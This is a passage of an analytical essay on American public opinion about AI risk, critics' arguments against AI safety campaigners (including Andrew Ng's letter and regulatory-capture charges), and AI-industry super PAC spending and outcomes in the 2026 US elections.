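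Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI progress in exchange for safety, though none tests the China argument cleanly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief Eric Schmidt set up to help America compete with China, so the result is unlikely to reflect a sponsor's wish for regulation. But the question didn't mention that slower development might let China take the lead.

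In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, three quarters of Democrats and three quarters of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be first. But the careful option mentioned keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and hostile countries, which few people would oppose. A better test would ask everyone about the same rules, but first tell a random half that critics expect the rules to help China overtake the United States. Also asking people how dangerous they think AI is would show whether hearing about China makes them less worried or just less willing to regulate.

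### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His accusation applies Andreessen's point about bootleggers to one company.

The record of most large AI companies does not fit the charge well. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the extinction statement in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, as did Google and Meta. OpenAI's president later became one of the largest donors to a campaign against state regulation. If these companies had issued warnings to obtain strict rules, they probably would not have fought such rules when lawmakers proposed them. A critic can answer that the companies wanted weak federal rules to replace strict state ones, and that talking about distant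 dangers helped them look responsible in the meantime.

The charge fits Anthropic better, because it has paid for political campaigns in favour of regulation. But these state laws mostly bind large developers, including Anthropic, and not small ones, which is the opposite of what the simple version of the charge implies. A very large company can still afford to comply more easily than a rival that has just grown big enough to be covered. The charge does not apply to university researchers who have nothing to sell.

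### Andrew Ng's case against the campaigners

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whose online AI courses reach a very large audience, combined several of these moves in a letter to his readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). The letter is one of the more considered statements of the critics' case. Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but disagrees with them. He also accepts that AI-enabled warfare is alarming and that lost jobs hurt families.

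Ng's main complaint is about message testing. A British group had tested warnings on a large sample and found that those about extinction did badly, while those about warfare, the environment, jobs and children did better. (Trippenbach and colleagues reported a similar ranking.) Ng thinks organisations that look for whichever message will turn people against AI are not reporting a concern they hold. He tells readers to check whether a campaigner's position changes with what seems to sway the public.

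This is a reasonable way to judge whether a group is sincere, but a poor way to judge whether its claims are true. A doctor who learns that smokers respond better to pictures of wrinkled skin than to cancer statistics may use the pictures, but that doesn't change the fact that smoking causes cancer. Somebody who fears extinction can also sincerely care about jobs. The test works better against a group whose claims contradict one another or that doesn't believe what it says, but Ng names no such group. His own side also tests messages, and the advertisers on both sides of the 2026 elections would have failed his test.

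Ng also disputes two of the warnings. He argues that data centres use energy very efficiently for the work they do, so blocking them would harm the environment. He adds that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway because they overhired during the pandemic. Both claims are plausible and easy to check against figures, but Ng gives none. Efficient data centres can still use more electricity in total if people build enough of them.

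Ng's best argument is an analogy with nuclear power. He writes that exaggerated fear held back nuclear plants, so countries burned more coal and gas, and the air pollution killed millions of people. Expense and accidents also slowed nuclear power, but his general point is sound. Delaying a useful technology out of caution can also cause deaths, and people rarely count those deaths as a failure of safety policy. Whether the analogy holds for AI depends on the worst case. A reactor accident is terrible but limited, and the world can recover and learn from it. If advanced AI could cause extinction, the analogy leaves out the outcome that most concerns the people who warn about AI risk. Ng is right to worry about the harm from delay if AI couldn't do that.

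The letter is close to a full inoculation. Ng warns readers to "be prepared for a flood of messages" on warfare and the environment, then gives them answers to some of the claims they will hear. A reader who trusts him should resist those messages better for a while. He also says his community "beat back" the extinction argument a couple of years earlier. Polls don't support this, at least for the public, since worry about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives. It may be truer of Washington, where officials began to talk about winning instead of safety.

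### Hoax, moral panic and psyop

"Hoax", the word Trump used in September 2026, is a stronger accusation than anything in Ng's letter because it implies that someone is spreading a story they know is false. Critics also call the warnings a "moral panic", meaning that people are sincerely frightened but out of proportion to the danger, or a "psyop" (psychological operation), meaning that someone is secretly directing the fear. No one can consistently believe that the same warning is all three, but critics can use any of these labels to turn the audience's attention from the argument to the people making it.

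The accusation of a "hoax" is weak because there is little sign of anyone lying about the basic fear. Many of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement work at universities and gained nothing obvious from it. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which embarrassed the company. This suggests that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong about the danger.

Andreessen had already called the reaction to AI a moral panic in 2023, though he conceded in the same essay that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. Some technologies that people panicked about turned out to be harmless, and others turned out to need strict rules. As for "psyop", a few rich donors do fund much of the work on AI risk, and campaigners do plan their messages together. But they do so fairly openly, and their opponents also have rich donors and planned messages.

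The labels also act as an advance warning. Somebody who has accepted that fears of AI are a hoax can treat each new warning as part of the hoax. But Trump did not refute any particular claim, and in the climate experiments a general warning protected people much less than a specific answer did. If his posts changed many minds, they probably did so mostly by signaling his party's position.

### The money raised for the 2026 elections

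The organised campaign began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. According to the *Washington Post*, as relayed in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, it aimed to "quash" the debate about whether AI might overpower humanity. The group said its aims were to support candidates who favour innovation and to oppose a patchwork of state laws.

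A rival network, Public First, followed within months. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, used official filings to trace the money behind both networks. Futurism describes two other groups, one belonging to Meta and one that David Sacks supports.

| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
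| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | One light national set of rules in place of state laws | $125 million received |
| Public First network | Anthropic; Dario Amodei and other donors | Stronger safeguards | $40 million from Anthropic; aimed to raise $75 million |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | State candidates friendly to the industry | $65 million planned |
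| Innovation Council | David Sacks | Support for Trump's AI policy | At least $100 million planned |

These figures mix claimed totals, planned spending and money already spent. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed a larger total of over $140 million. The Innovation Council's $100 million was only planned, and by July the council hadn't started spending on races, according to Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* (2026). Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state-level races by August, most of it from Meta and Google.

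Anthropic stipulated that its gift to a nonprofit associated with Public First could not be used on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition limits what Anthropic paid for directly, but when one donor funds lobbying and research, more of the other donors' money is left for elections.

Some campaigning took place outside the elections. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for the six-month pause in 2023, ran an $8 million campaign supporting the warnings. On the other side, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, Build American AI, spent almost $500,000 on a mailing list of supporters and presented it as grassroots activism. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that the group had recruited most of these supporters through paid advertisements. The article also casts doubt on Public First's nonprofit, which claims to be fighting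 "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion.

### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for or against candidates in the 2026 elections and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. One in Utah praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another in Texas praised Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future, which has one arm for each party, paid for both. In Texas, Public First likewise supported a Republican with advertisements that sounded friendly to Trump and a Democrat with advertisements that sounded hostile to him.

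Months earlier, a report on ArcaMax had called the text of both networks' advertisements generic and quoted one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. The networks' leaders explained their approach in NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Brad Carson of Public First said that few people vote mainly on AI and that worries about living costs and corruption can't be separated from it. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future said that the debate was at an early stage and would mature as people learned more. Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have used the same tactic, because an advertisement only has to get their preferred candidate elected.

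Most of the money therefore didn't pay for counter-messages. Telling voters that a candidate stood up to drug companies gives them no reason to become more or less afraid of AI. The spending could still change policy through the candidates who won.

Voters could learn little from the groups' names. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that at least seven congressional candidates in Texas had received over $2.8 million in support from AI-linked committees with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and a dull name hides a committee's link to the industry unless somebody tells voters who is paying.

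Several of the exceptions concerned Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that an early advertisement against him argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation. Joe Lonsdale, a backer of Leading the Future and co-founder of the software company Palantir, said that Bores would "make us lose to China", according to Common Dreams. Other advertisements did not mention AI laws and instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which serves the immigration police. Bores said he had left because of the company's work for them.

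Public First's Democratic arm replied by telling voters that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat. The reply used source discrediting to defend a man who warns about AI, and some of the people it discredited make AI.

An advertisement in Kansas came closer to defending the technology directly. It promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The group behind it spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican candidate, who lost. The seat changed hands for many reasons, so the result can't be used to judge the advertisement's effect.

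### A retreat to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the party primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June. They then pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Sledge, who calculated these figures, takes this as a sign that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future has said that money does more in primaries, where it can make an unknown candidate familiar and influence their approach to AI. Both explanations may be true, but only Sledge's accounts for why the industry's allies would want to keep quiet.

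Some donors had doubts too. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

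On 3 November, the Democrats won decisively. NDTV Profit gives these totals for the two networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

(An independent tracker that White runs put all spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate seats at $79 million, so the groups' own totals presumably include other things.)

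Leading the Future had a much higher success rate than Public First (85% against 59%), but many of its candidates were running in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 30% chance, about 41 (85%) would be expected to win even if the money made no difference.

Leading the Future lost the competitive general-election race on which it spent the most. Groups linked to it spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. These losses are weak evidence about AI money, because over $64 million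 of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry for a single race in Ohio.

Public First's record was also mixed. It helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. But it spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost, and several Republicans it backed lost in November. Bores's defeat was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Michigan Public reported before the vote that the heavy advertising seemed mainly to have made Bores better known.

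Politicians don't always side with the groups that helped elect them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards after his victory and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". The spending may still have made both men more willing to listen to the group. NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent can block a law much more easily than its supporters can pass one.

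Meanwhile, many Democrats attacked the industry openly. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, so it has a reason to count generously. Most of the advertisements linked the companies to living costs, data centres or corruption, and only some warned about AI itself. Even so, voters in many places must have seen more advertisements attacking the industry than defending it.

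### Polls that advocates paid for

In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

Polls about the AI industry's political donations need more careful interpretation. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns against the industry's influence. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC. That answer is easy to give, and hardly anyone tells a pollster that a donation from a disliked industry makes a candidate more attractive. Respondents were also told that the money came from the AI industry, which most real voters never learned because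 the groups had such uninformative names. The poll suggests that exposing a donor could hurt a candidate, but it doesn't show that the donations made any candidate lose.

Two polls on SB 1047 found very different levels of support after describing the bill differently. In the summer of 2024, the AI Policy Institute described it to Californians as a requirement for safety tests, with liability for catastrophic harm, and 59% supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 28% supported it. Few respondents could have known much about the bill beforehand, so both polls measured reactions to the descriptions. Together they form a rough, unplanned experiment on counter-messages, and they suggest that an alarming account of a little-known bill can greatly reduce support for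 it, even when the account is misleading.

### Why lasting concern does not mean the campaigns failed

After three years of essays and more than $100 million of election spending, Americans are at least as worried about AI as before. The effect of the counter-messages is unknown because there is no control group that went without them. In 2026 alone, people also heard about the attack on Hugging Face, rising electricity bills and the warnings of former employees. If those events alone would have raised the share of worried people by 8 points, but it rose by 3, the counter-messages could have lowered it by 5 points even though every poll showed an increase.

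National polls are also poorly suited to measuring a campaign's effect. Suppose an advertisement reaches 5% of voters and lowers the share of worried people among them by 6 points, which would be a strong effect. The national figure would fall by 0.3 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Polls also don't measure resistance to later opposing messages, which Mobil's advertisements produced. Ng's readers may likewise dismiss later warnings that would otherwise have alarmed them.

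Public concern about AI may be the wrong measure of whether these campaigns succeed. Someone who accepts the argument about China can remain just as afraid of AI and still oppose the rules. The campaign against SB 1047 needed to convince only the governor, and the bill failed even though most polls showed that Californians supported it. Likewise, Leading the Future could lose all public support and still get what it wants if what happened to Bores deters enough members of Congress from supporting AI rules.

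These points don't show that the campaigns worked. The persistence of concern counts against large claims, such as that critics have defeated the extinction argument among the public. It is also consistent with the focus groups who disbelieved much of an optimistic script. But the campaigns may still have had a small or local effect. Researchers could look for one by comparing neighbouring counties that receive different television stations, where an advertisement about AI aired in only one of them. The 2026 elections offer few chances to do this because so little of the advertising was about AI. A group such as Build American AI or the Future of Life Institute could learn much more by randomly choosing which towns get its next campaign first, then surveying all the towns before the rest get it.
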